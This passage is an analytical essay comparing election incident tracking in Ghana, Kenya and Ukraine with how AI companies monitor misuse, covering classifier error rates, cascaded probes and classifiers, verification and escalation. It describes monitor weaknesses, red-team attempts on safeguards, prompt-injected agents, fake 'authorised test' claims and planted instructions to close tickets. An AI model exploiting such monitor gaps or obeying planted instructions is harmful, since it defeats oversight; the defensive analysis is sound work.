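Even these results may overstate how well the software would perform. iRevolutions' *Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring Elections (AIME)* (2013), an earlier post about the project, acknowledges Georgia Tech professor Michael Best's point that the preliminary results were too optimistic because the reports already had a structure before the software analysed them. On polling day a classifier would have to work on raw messages.

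Meier tried again with Nigeria's 2015 election, using 571 hand-labelled tweets. Recall on violence rose only to 33 per cent. If a centre had used either model to filter what its readers saw, most reports of violence would not have reached them.

Magomere and Hale (2025), in *Scaling Crowdsourced Election Monitoring*, had much more data and better language models. They used 14,181 labelled reports from Kenya's 2017 and 2022 elections and split the work into two steps. One model separated informative reports from the rest, and another sorted the informative ones into five types, such as security issues and voting issues. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall:

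F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into one score that stays close to the lower of the two. A filter with 90 per cent precision and 10 per cent recall has an F1 of 18 per cent, although their ordinary average is 50 per cent. The best models reached an F1 of 77 per cent for finding informative reports and 75 per cent for sorting them. The models did better when given the three previous reports, the time of arrival and a score for the tone of the text as context.

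A centre rarely has labelled reports from the election it is about to monitor, so Magomere and Hale also tested their models on 1,051 reports from Nigeria's 2023 election. A model trained only on Kenyan reports had an F1 score of 72 per cent on Kenyan reports but 59 per cent on the Nigerian ones. Further training on 105 Nigerian reports raised its score to 63 per cent, while a model trained on those 105 reports alone scored 45 per cent. When there is little new data, adapting an existing model evidently works better than training a new one, but even the adapted model recognised only half of the Nigerian reports about security.

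The models also did worse in Swahili, finding 52 per cent of the informative reports compared with 73 per cent in English, with equal precision. The Swahili test had only 87 reports, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap probably arose because the training data contained 9,573 English reports and only 338 Swahili ones. A centre that relied on such a model would miss more reports from Swahili speakers without noticing, and an AI company could make the same mistake with a monitor trained mostly on English conversations.

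Magomere and Hale examined a sample of the mistakes and attributed 31 per cent to superficial resemblance, for instance when words like "hurt" or "ghost" could make a harmless message look like a security issue. In another 26 per cent, the human label was wrong.

Human labels are a serious problem. *Uchaguzi-2022* (Mondini, Kotonya and colleagues, 2024) presents 14,169 reports from Kenya's 2022 election that volunteers sorted into ten topics. Another 86,000 reports stayed unsorted because there were too few people to do it. Two thirds of the sorted reports were opinions, and about 2 per cent concerned security. An expert then reviewed 500 of the sorted reports, deliberately including many from the rarer topics, and agreed with the volunteers' choice of topic only 50.4 per cent of the time.

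The researchers gave several language models 25 examples each and tested them against the expert. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 54.6 per cent overall, slightly better than the volunteers. But when every topic counted equally, the volunteers scored higher, 48.6 to 39.7, because the model did badly on rare topics. It identified none of the reports about polling station administration or staffing.

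Those zeros would matter less in practice than they appear to. One message, sent at 6:34 in the morning, said that a primary school had no voting materials and no election officials. The expert filed it under polling station administration, while Llama labelled it as voting issues. A tracker would have seen the message either way. Magomere and Hale merged staffing, polling station and voting problems into one category, and a centre that only needs to decide what to read could do the same. Labelling such a message as an opinion would be a much more serious error, since the centre might then discard it.

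Wang and colleagues tested six models on their US posts, giving them written definitions of five categories but no examples. They compared the majority vote of three models with that of three human workers on 1,000 posts. On average, the models found 85 per cent of the posts that people had called speculation and 81 per cent of those they had called conspiracy. The figures were 64 per cent for hate speech, 62 per cent for sensationalism and 49 per cent for satire.

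The models agreed with each other more than the human workers did, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of stable labelling. This agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because models trained on similar text may make the same errors. The human labels used as the standard were not fully reliable either. Conservative workers, for instance, applied "speculation" less often than others and "hate speech" more often.

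These categories would not make a good filter for an election centre, since about 60 per cent of the posts received at least one label. The study's cost figures are more useful. Labelling 1,000 posts cost $0.05 with the cheapest model and $8.97 with the most expensive, compared with an estimated $130 for one human worker. At those prices, a centre could have used a language model to label all 300,517 of Ghana's reports for between $15 and $2,700. The most expensive model was slightly worse than the others at matching the human labels, and an open model costing $0.17 per 1,000 posts did best in most categories.

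A centre today has no financial reason to leave a quarter of its stream unprocessed, as Ghana's did. The recall figures are still a reason not to let a classifier discard reports that nobody has read. It would be safer to have the classifier set the order in which people read reports, so that an error usually delays a report instead of hiding it.

### What happens when real cases are rare

Suppose that 600 of 300,000 reports matter, which is close to the proportion in Ghana. Suppose also that a filter catches 90 per cent of those reports (its recall) and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the others (its false-positive rate).

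- Real reports passed: 600 × 0.90 = 540
- False alarms: 299,400 × 0.05 = 14,970
- Precision: 540 / (540 + 14,970) = 3.5 per cent

Someone reading the reports that pass the filter would find 28 false alarms for every real one. The filter is still worth having because it saves so much reading time. Wang and colleagues' human workers took an average of 28 seconds per post. At that speed, reading the whole stream would take about 2,330 hours, while reading the 15,510 reports that pass would take 121 hours.

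A second filter with 80 per cent recall and the same 5 per cent false-positive rate would keep 432 of the 540 real reports and about 749 of the false alarms, assuming its errors are independent of the first filter's. Precision would rise to 37 per cent, and reading what remains would take nine hours. But the centre would lose another 108 real reports, lowering overall recall to 0.90 × 0.80, or 72 per cent.

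The numbers are more extreme for AI systems. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations involve serious misuse, and a monitor has 90 per cent recall and a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate. It finds 90 of the real cases and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision is 0.9 per cent. That is lower than the election filter's precision, even though the monitor is 50 times less likely to flag a harmless item. If a second, independent monitor with 80 per cent recall and the same false-positive rate checks the flagged conversations, 72 real cases and about 10 false alarms remain, which raises precision to 88 per cent.

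That last figure depends almost entirely on independence. Two monitors that learned from the same examples may both react to a student's question about how a famous computer worm spread. If half of the conversations that wrongly trip the first monitor also trip the second, 5,000 false alarms remain instead of 10:

| | Real cases passed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election reports, one filter | 540 | 14,970 | 3.5% | 90% |
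| Election reports, two independent filters | 432 | 749 | 37% | 72% |
| AI conversations, one monitor | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 90% |
| AI conversations, two independent monitors | 72 | 10 | 88% | 72% |
| AI conversations, two monitors that share half their false alarms | 72 | 5,000 | 1.4% | 72% |

Shared misses are different, because they do no extra harm when an item has to pass both monitors. The first monitor has already lost those cases. In the best case, overall recall would be 80 per cent instead of 72. To miss fewer cases, a company might instead flag anything that either monitor picks up. Two independent monitors would then catch 98 of the 100 cases but raise about 20,000 false alarms. If the second monitor also misses every case that the first one misses, they catch only 90, and the second adds no recall. Whichever way a team combines its monitors, it should test them on the same items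 and count the errors they share.

The arithmetic also explains why a model with a good F1 score in the laboratory may have a much lower one in use. In Magomere and Hale's data, 34 per cent of the reports were informative. Their model found 73 per cent of the informative English reports and wrongly passed 17 per cent of the others, which gave it an F1 of 70 per cent on informative reports. If only one report in 500 were real and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be below 1 per cent and its F1 below 2 per cent, because it would wrongly pass far more harmless reports for each real one it found.

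For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) sets a fixed limit on the share of harmless conversations a monitor may flag and measures how much misuse it catches within that limit, rather than using F1. The paper notes that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark built to study it.

### Cheap monitors first, costly monitors second

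AI developers build their monitors in stages largely to save money. Checking every exchange with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running a chatbot. Many false alarms are acceptable in a cheap first stage, because a flag there leads to another check and the user notices nothing.

Of the monitors in use, a probe needs the least computation. As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Because the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or part of one), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

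Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic use monitors to look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They began with a single classifier that checked every exchange. They then put a model about a third as large in front of it, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the known attacks in their test data. The small model sent about 10 per cent of traffic on to the larger classifier. Together with more efficient models and software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The small model still accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining cost because it had to check every exchange.

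Replacing the small model with a probe removed most of that expense. The researchers tested the new system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system based its final decision on a weighted average of both scores. It flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic and cost about a fortieth as much as the original single classifier. At those rates, the larger classifier would check 550,000 of every 10 million exchanges, and the system would flag 5,000.

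Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.38 per cent for an earlier system, so 0.05 per cent is a large improvement, though it is slightly higher than the 0.036 per cent for the two-stage version without a probe. Both the 0.05 and 0.036 per cent figures count correct and mistaken flags together, so they don't measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. If 100 of the 10 million exchanges were real misuse, at most 2 per cent of the 5,000 flags could be correct.

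Recall is harder to establish, since nobody knows how much misuse the live traffic contained. Anthropic had testers try to get past the safeguards. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe, compared with five in 569,000 on the version without it and 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. The trend is encouraging, but the rate for the system with the probe is very imprecise because it is based on one discovery.

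Google DeepMind has published error rates for a different problem, which is recognising requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes with Gemini models that had instructions to classify each request. These are some of the results for the probe they selected and for two of the models:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
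|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations of several turns | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Attacks missed in single short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks missed in conversations of several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |

All three mistake defenders for attackers. Someone who asks how a past data breach happened, or who wants code checked for weaknesses, uses much the same vocabulary as an intruder. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10 million conversations are harmless questions about security and nearly all the rest are ordinary. At the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ordinary conversations would produce about 30,000 false alarms and the security questions another 14,000, so 1 per cent of the traffic would cause almost a third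 of the false alarms. A second monitor is likely to misclassify the same conversations, and adding a stage helps least when both stages make the same mistakes.

Kramár and colleagues accepted this deliberately. When they set their thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a security question. Those weights may well suit a general chatbot, but a company whose customers are mostly security professionals would probably need different ones. It should look at the separate error rates before trusting a single overall score.

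The Google DeepMind team also combined the two kinds of monitor. The system accepts an exchange if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends only the uncertain cases to a Gemini model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and it sent 8 per cent of requests to Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since put probes of this kind into its public Gemini products.

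A team can widen that uncertain band to miss less, but this takes more computing, as *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) explains for a similar system whose early stages run on ordinary processors. On four of its datasets, the width hardly affected F1. On a fifth, which covered toxic language, the developers had set an unusually low threshold for flagging. As a result, the wider band sent most items to the last stage, and the average check took 75 milliseconds instead of 59. A team that changes one threshold should therefore check how many more items reach the later stages.

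Anthropic's results support combining monitors that work in different ways. A probe and a small classifier together stopped more attacks than two classifiers did, although the two classifiers cost more to run. The probe's scores also matched the classifier's less closely than the two classifiers' scores matched each other, even though all were trained on similar data. An election centre combines methods in a similar way when it has people read the reports that a keyword search finds. The search misses unexpected wording, and readers make mistakes when they are tired or lack context, so their errors probably overlap less than those of two keyword lists would, though nobody appears to have measured this.

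What a monitor is told to judge can matter as much as how it is built. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, and in others a harmful instruction had reached the agent through an email or another outside source. The researchers scored each monitor by how often it ranked a harmful transcript above a harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the split tasks and 0.99 on the outside instructions, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on the outside instructions.

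Good ranking did not guarantee a timely warning. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came after the agent's first harmful step and before the task was complete. Every monitor did poorly on the split tasks. Flagging too early interrupts work that is still harmless, and flagging too late cannot undo harm such as data theft.

Their limit on false alarms is also high, at 10 per cent of harmless transcripts. Across 10 million harmless conversations, that would allow a million false alarms, so a developer would need to see results at a limit of 0.1 per cent or below before relying on any of these monitors in a live product.

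## Checking reports and handling false alarms

Filtering leaves a team with a shorter list of unconfirmed incidents. During Ghana's 2012 election, the tracking centre reviewed more than 250,000 posts in 48 hours and opened 350 incidents, according to *X Factor, Twitter and Ghana’s democracy* (2012), a blog post from DFID, the British aid department that funded the centre. Other team members then had to find out which incidents were real.

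### From a report to a verdict

The checkers usually began by contacting the person who sent the report. In Ghana, they tweeted back to ask for details. A sender can often say which polling station is involved and whether they saw the trouble or only heard about it.

Elect.UA, which monitored Ukraine's 2012 parliamentary election, also investigated the senders. Ayala Iacucci, in *Monitoring and Verifying During the Ukrainian Parliamentary Election*, describes how 16 administrators in Kyiv searched for a sender's other accounts, affiliations and mentions in the press. They then noted which parts of the who, what, when, where and why of each report they could prove. The system tagged reports from the project's 36 journalists and from trained observers as verified on arrival, without these checks. That saved a lot of work, but an observer's mistake would not be caught by these checks.

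Next, a checker looks for a second source. Under Ushahidi's guide for people who run its software, the checker can accept two text messages from different phone numbers, or a text that confirms a report from another medium, but should first make sure that one person hasn't sent both reports. The guide advises against marking tweets as verified, because retweets can make one claim look like many. It also warns of "poisoned data", such as false reports of intimidation that one candidate's supporters send to damage a rival. Requiring two phone numbers is weak protection against an organised group, which can easily find a second phone.

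Pictures and videos need their own checks. The Election Integrity Partnership's analysts used reverse image searches to find earlier copies of a picture, which exposes old photos passed off as new. Elect.UA's administrators looked for landmarks and compared the light and clothing with the supposed time and place. In videos, they also listened for dialect, slang and background noise.

The locations on a map of reports can be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. Mondini and colleagues mention that Kenya's Uchaguzi platform assigned reports without a location to a default point in central Nairobi so that they would still appear on the map. A cluster of pins there might only mean that many people left out their location.

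If the online evidence isn't enough, someone has to go and look. Elect.UA sent doubtful reports to an observer or journalist nearby. GhanaFact, a fact-checking organisation, placed two journalists in the situation rooms of two observer groups, where they could reach more than 5,000 observers. These checks can confirm reports as well as refute them. During Ghana's 2024 election, observers confirmed a WhatsApp claim that a shooting in the Tolon constituency had killed someone.

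Claims about how a procedure works can't be checked by visiting a location. In September 2024, Donald Trump claimed that the law on overseas voting let people get ballots by email without any identity check. Tomson, Starbird and colleagues (2025) describe in *Being Sensemakers* how their research manager at the University of Washington phoned an election technology expert and a former teacher who had voted from abroad, while a law student studied the statute. The team published its explanation about a week later.

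Checkers should write down what they did. WatchTheVoteATL told Atlanta's volunteers to note every action in the incident's comments, so that a colleague could take over without repeating the same calls. In Kenya, volunteers also had to select from a list every method they had used.

Ushahidi's *Verification*, the instructions for those Kenyan volunteers, has them mark each report as verified, false or unverified. If they are uncertain, they choose "unverified" and say that they tried to check it. Reports that nobody has opened yet are also labelled "unverified", and only a separate mark shows whether the checking task is complete. A team that shares its list with responders should use different labels for "not yet checked" and "checked but undecided", because more checking may settle reports in the first group but probably won't settle those in the second.

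Many reports are never verified. By 18 March 2013, two weeks after Kenya's election, Uchaguzi had verified 2,699 of its 4,964 contributions, or 54 per cent, according to WAN-IFRA. The unverified reports still had some use. A security manager who described the day for ICT4Peace used the map, including reports of doubtful reliability, to follow the general mood. He compared it with Twitter and with information from his own people on the ground.

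Careful checking can also be slow. On 28 September 2012, Elect.UA received an anonymous message that a stranger had intimidated a candidate, Leonid Datsenko, to make him withdraw. A reliable news outlet published a record of the exchange the next day, but the administrators waited to confirm the report until after a press conference on 1 October, when local police also acknowledged the case. A three-day check was acceptable in the middle of a campaign but would have been useless on polling day.

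### Stolen ballot boxes and other false alarms

By one o'clock on a polling day in Ghana, the tracking centre was following reports of stolen ballot boxes. In its bulletin from that hour, reproduced in WatchTheVoteATL's slides, the centre noted that domestic observers and police headquarters had found many of these reports false.

MyJoyOnline reported a police account from the Ashanti Region, probably from the same election. Officers visited the polling stations that people had named, spoke to the presiding officials and found that nobody had tried to steal a ballot box. By then, the rumour had already led a mob near the university in Kumasi to beat a man they took for a thief. According to the police, he had only complained that his party's agent was sitting too far from the voting. The police had an interest in reporting a calm region, so the observers' separate finding that many such reports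 were false is better evidence.

The same kind of rumour spread online in 2016, when a report claimed that two people had snatched a ballot box in South Suntreso, also in Kumasi. GhanaWeb reported that the Electoral Commission checked and tweeted that no one had tried to take a box and that voting was unaffected. A team that expects a rumour to recur can arrange beforehand whom to call to check it.

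During Kenya's 2013 election, Map Kibera, a citizen-mapping group in Nairobi's slums, did most of its checking by telephone. It had trained reporters at the polling stations it covered. According to Map Kibera's *How slum communities came together to help prevent election violence* (2013), its verification team followed up every report with a call and dismissed several false alarms. When a candidate at a tallying centre in Mathare tried to reject the results, people began to send text messages saying that violence had broken out. The team asked its reporters at the centre, who found the claims exaggerated, and it raised no alarm.

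Knowing most of its sources helped the team. ICTworks' *Citizen election reporting in Kenya was a breakthrough in online-offline collaboration* (2013) says that trained volunteers and local groups, rather than anonymous members of the public, sent most of the messages. In a comment on the article, Ayala Iacucci objected that routing reports through an intermediary could lose time in a serious emergency, and that anecdotes could not show whether the system had worked. Map Kibera didn't say how many reports it dismissed or whether any of them later turned out to be true. A team that counts only the rumours it stopped will not notice when it has dismissed a real incident.

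### Claims that resist checking

The Partnership's analysts looked for fact-checks by election officials, news outlets and fact-checking organisations instead of doing their own, and found at least one for about 42 per cent of the in-scope tickets. If a ticket concerned a particular area, they could also send a short summary to the Center for Internet Security, which passed it to the local official who might know the answer.

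Fact-checkers had not yet reached the claims in some of the other tickets. Other claims would have been hard to settle however quickly they worked. A whistleblower's account might be unconfirmed or conflict with other accounts, and a conspiracy theory might blame forces that nobody could observe. Some tickets concerned calls for violence, which are neither true nor false.

The most difficult claims started from a fact. A post might use a real discovery of discarded ballots to suggest fraud large enough to change the result. Labeling the whole post "true" or "false" would mislead people. It is better to split the post into separate claims, as Elect.UA did with its five questions, and record a verdict on each. The same approach suits a complaint that an AI agent "sabotaged" a project. The logs can show whether the agent deleted the project's files, but "sabotaged" is a claim about why it did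 so.

### Acting before anyone is sure

Atlanta's rule of creating an incident when in doubt leaves the checkers to resolve that doubt. The centre escalated about 30 of its 187 incidents, so the team spent some time on roughly five in six that went no further. That is worthwhile if a check takes a few minutes and a missed incident could end in violence, but not if each check takes a day.

Checkers face a similar choice when they cannot reach a verdict in time. A simple rule is to act when

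*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the report is true, *H* is the harm that the action would avoid if it is true, and *C* is the cost of the action if it turns out to be needless. Dividing both sides by *H* gives the lowest probability at which it makes sense to act, which is *C* / *H*.

Suppose an automated monitor flags a customer who may be using an AI agent to steal data from another company. A reviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this is happening. Banning the customer now would prevent $50,000 of harm if the suspicion is right, but would cost an honest business $20,000 if it is wrong. Pausing the agent for an hour would prevent $40,000 of harm, since some data may already have been stolen, and would cost an honest business $500.

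| | Expected harm avoided (*p* × *H*) | Cost if needless (*C*) | Lowest probability for acting (*C* / *H*) | Act at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the customer | $5,000 | $20,000 | 40% | No |
| Pause the agent for an hour | $4,000 | $500 | 1.25% | Yes |

The company should pause the agent and use the hour to read the logs. If the logs raise the probability to 60 per cent, the expected harm avoided by a ban rises to $30,000 and the ban becomes worthwhile. If they show an honest customer doing routine maintenance, the company restarts the agent and apologises.

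A step that the team can undo has a lower threshold because a mistake costs less. It may also buy time to find out more. (The rule is slightly too cautious when the action costs nothing if the report is true. In that case *C* counts only with probability 1 − *p*, and the threshold for the ban falls from 40 to 29 per cent.)

Election teams did roughly this without writing down a formula. When several people reported groups of young men gathering in Kibera, the police sent a helicopter to look before anybody knew what the groups intended. The check took few resources, and the crowds soon dispersed, though nobody can say whether the helicopter was the reason. Broadcasting an unconfirmed report of a stolen ballot box should require much more certainty, because a mob could beat someone before a correction goes out. Closing a polling station is also harder to reverse than it looks, since some voters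 who leave will not come back.

The rule works only if the estimates are accurate, and they are easiest to get wrong when the harm falls on someone else. An AI company loses one subscription when it bans an honest user, but the user may lose a week's work. If the company counts only its own loss, it will ban too readily. Low thresholds also cause many false alarms. A team that pauses every agent with a 1.25 per cent chance of being dangerous will interrupt about 79 honest customers for each real attacker.

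### Checking an alert about an AI system

An AI company can often settle a factual question within minutes by reading its logs, if it kept them and the activity happened on its own systems.

A checker can also rerun the input, whereas an election monitor can't replay what happened at a polling station. The rerun should use the same model version, the same hidden instructions from the product's developer and the same documents. If the system is an agent, the checker needs a copy of its environment, because rerunning it on live systems could repeat the damage.

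Rerunning the input from a complaint can confirm a fault, but one harmless answer doesn't show that the complaint was false, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose in 2 per cent of its answers to a question. The chance that 50 reruns all give the right dose is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. The checker would need 149 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once.

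The third option is to ask the user, much as the Ghanaian team tweeted back to a sender. Someone who complained will usually be glad to explain. Someone under suspicion may be a security consultant hired to attack the system, or an intruder claiming to be one, so the company can ask for evidence that it can confirm with the system's owner. But asking also warns a real attacker, so it may make sense to limit the account first.

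Intent often remains unknown after all three checks. Two people can ask the same question about a piece of malware, one to write it and the other to detect it, and leave identical logs. In such cases, the checker should record what happened as verified and the intent as undecided. The company can still choose a response that doesn't depend on intent, such as withholding the most dangerous details from everyone.

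**Wrongful suspensions.** Google DeepMind's probe for cyberattacks wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions. If its errors were independent, someone who asked ten such questions would have a 50 per cent chance of at least one false flag. In practice a person's questions resemble one another, so some security professionals would probably get many flags and others none. A company that suspended accounts after a single flag would therefore lock out many security professionals.

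Repeated flags may come from the same mistake made several times, so a reviewer should read the conversations instead of counting the flags. A suspended user also needs a way to appeal without access to the account, and someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal.

People can confuse a realistic drill with a real emergency. *On Using Synthetic Social Media Stimuli in an Emergency Preparedness Functional Exercise* (Hampton, Bhatt and colleagues, 2015) describes a drill about two radiological attacks in the American Midwest. Hospital, fire and city press officers followed a stream of about 32,000 posts, which mixed invented messages about the attacks with unrelated chatter. The researchers put a banner at the top of the screen saying it was all a test. An emergency-management instructor had told them of an earlier exercise in which a press officer confused the real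 and the simulated, and local news outlets noticed.

AI companies run tests of this kind all the time. If they weren't labelled as tests, the attempts by Anthropic's testers to get past its safeguards would look like an enormous attack. The monitoring team needs a list of test accounts and dates, and has to keep it outside the conversations, because any attacker can type that a request is part of an authorised test. The team should still check activity that matches the list, because a test can cause a real incident for someone else, for example if an agent reaches another company's server.

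**Faked screenshots.** Anyone can edit the text on a web page before taking a screenshot. A real screenshot can also mislead, for instance if the user told the chatbot to play a villain and cropped out that instruction. In the Partnership's discarded ballots example, people likewise told a false story about a true fact. A company can look for the exchange in its logs if it knows the account and the approximate time. Outsiders should ask for a shared link to the whole conversation, which is harder to fake, though it may still leave out settings that shaped the answer. Studies that collect incidents from public posts, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues did, depend heavily on such checks.

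### When reports cost almost nothing to write

All these procedures assume that checkers can keep up with the reports. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations, could no longer keep up in 2026. curl isn't an AI system, but almost everyone who reports security flaws in it now uses AI to find them or write them up.

In 2025 the curl project received three or four reports a week. Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that seven experienced maintainers assessed them, tested any code that came with them and questioned the reporters. Each assessment took a few hours to several days.

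Many of the AI-written reports at that time were worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, examined one in a 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The report named a function that didn't exist and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened. LWN lists what the project tried. It asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until they stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On 1 February 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which paid for confirmed flaws, and left HackerOne, the site that handled the reports.

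When the project returned to the site in March, the fabricated reports had almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities at 15 to 16 per cent, equal to or slightly above the level before the flood. Stenberg, who posts as bagder, attributed the change to tooling rather than the end of the bounty: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

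The better reports were harder to cope with because they arrived at about twice the 2025 rate and a maintainer can't dismiss a plausible report at a glance. The project stopped accepting reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, told subscribers that about ten a day came in during the second half of October. Even at three hours each, ten reports would take 30 hours of work a day.

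From 26 October, the curl project required people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, where anyone could help assess them. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. More serious flaws stay private, and people are unlikely to report them publicly by mistake because reporters almost never understate a flaw's severity.

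An AI company can't copy all of this. It can't close its reporting channel for a month if a message might concern someone in danger, and it can't publish complaints that contain private conversations. But it can ask for the conversation's identifier and use software to match the complaint to a log before a person reads it. Victims and outside researchers often have no identifier, so they need a separate way to report.

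curl's experience also weakens an old rule of verification. Several people now run the same tools on the same code and send in detailed duplicates. Ten reports from ten strangers may therefore come from one model's analysis, and a checker who counts them as ten independent sources will be too confident.

### What a language model can check

The same project provides some evidence on how far to trust a model's verdict. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that uses AI to search open-source software for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers went through all of them, with the results that Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published:

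| The maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| An ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner correctly reported a problem in the code in 41 of the 45 cases (91 per cent). It was much worse at judging whether the problem mattered. The one completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the weakness it warned about.

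These results come from one project, and the maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the 11 per cent figure. The system also looked for flaws itself, whereas a checker judges somebody else's report. Still, the results fit what Stenberg had seen in hundreds of other reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he notes that AI tools often produce good reproducers (code that triggers the problem so that others can see it). The tools are poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at rating severity, but so are human reporters.

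This suggests giving a language model the parts of a check that have a definite test. It can find the relevant lines in a log, rerun an input 149 times, look for duplicates or search for an older copy of a photograph. A person can confirm the result quickly because the model can attach the line, the output or the picture. For now, people should decide whether the incident matters, what the user intended and whether to ban somebody.

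A model's decision to dismiss a report needs particular care, because usually nobody looks at a closed ticket again. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about a fifth of the cyberattacks in multi-turn conversations. Newer models may do better, but a team should measure this on its own cases. It can give the model old tickets with known outcomes and count wrongful dismissals separately from wrongful confirmations. Some of the test tickets should contain instructions to close the case, since an attacker can put the same instructions in a conversation the model will later judge.

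## Escalating to people who can act

A tracking centre can confirm that voting has stopped at a polling station, but it has no officers to send there. It has to escalate the incident, that is, pass it to someone with the authority and resources to act. Election centres arranged these contacts before the vote, because police commanders and platform policy teams are hard to reach on polling day and have little reason to trust a stranger.

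### Responders found before polling day

According to the training slides from WatchTheVoteATL, the organisation that leads a centre builds relationships with election authorities before the vote, and volunteers start reading posts only on election day. In Ghana, Pen Plus Bytes won the trust of the main institutions before placing representatives inside them.

The 2012 case of the queue-jumping voters in Greater Accra shows what these placements were for. The centre passed a still unconfirmed report to its representative at police headquarters, and the police then brought in the security task force, which sent reinforcements. The centre's volunteers did not need to know which unit was nearest or who could authorise reinforcements, because people at headquarters knew. Without the representative, a volunteer would have had to persuade a police switchboard that a social-media post deserved attention.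 The slides don't record how long any step took, so the case can't show how much time the placement saved.

For the 2016 election, the centre chose its own staff or media experts as representatives. Besides forwarding messages, one of the two who sat with the domestic observers double-checked incidents from WhatsApp to avoid wasting the observers' time. The security task force instead gave WhatsApp reports extra weight. Its own monitoring team also used Aggie, but without the WhatsApp connection, so it could not get these reports itself.

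The representative at the Electoral Commission also gave the centre a much larger audience. Moreno and colleagues counted 264 visitors to the website while the centre was operating, and 486 Twitter followers some weeks later. The Commission had 22,200 followers, and it worked with the representative to tweet corrections to some of the false reports the centre had received.

The representative at the Commission could take a single voter's problem as far as the Electoral Commissioner. In one case, a woman wrote to the centre on WhatsApp because polling station officials would not let her proxy vote for her, although she believed she had met the requirements. The centre's team lead spoke to her and contacted the representative, who exchanged messages and calls with the woman and her husband while working with the Electoral Commissioner and the public relations officer. The public relations officer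 then took over and settled the matter with the husband.

Moreno and colleagues found the effect of the centre's work hard to assess because the centre seldom learned what happened after it escalated a case. Monitors described ten of the 15 incidents that had WhatsApp reports attached as "escalated", but they used the word both for sending a message to the Commission or the task force and for posting an item on the centre's little-read website.

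Kenya's Uchaguzi project added a separate route for emergencies. A report normally goes through three tiers of volunteers. The first structures it, the second translates and locates it, and the third publishes and verifies it. Ushahidi's *Digital Response Teams Overview* describes an emergency team, made up of the leaders of all the other teams, that can mark a post for urgent processing and escalate it to response partners. Since each leader works with a different stage, one of them should be able to spot an urgent report at any stage. An AI company needs a similar route, so that a message about a threat to someone's life doesn't wait behind complaints about wrong answers.

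Microsoft advises companies to set up channels between their security, engineering, legal, ethics, communications and customer-support staff in advance, and to test them in exercises. Election monitors can also place a volunteer in a police headquarters for three days. That is less practical for an AI company, because a chatbot has users in many countries all year and few people would want a company employee permanently stationed with the police. Named contacts at the company and the police could do much of the same job, provided that each knows what the other can do and answers at night.

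### Why a reply is not a remedy

Before it began monitoring, the Election Integrity Partnership invited social-media companies to join its ticket system. The companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Google, YouTube, Twitter, TikTok, Reddit, Nextdoor, Discord and Pinterest accepted. When an analyst tagged one of them on a ticket, the evidence went to someone who had agreed to receive it. The Partnership had no contacts at Parler, Gab or 4chan, so it could watch false claims on those platforms but had nobody there to report them to.

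It tagged an outside organisation on 363 of its 639 in-scope tickets, or 57 per cent. Some of these tags reported content that seemed to break a platform's rules. Others only kept an organisation informed or suggested that a claim needed a fact-check. The four companies that it tagged most often usually answered:

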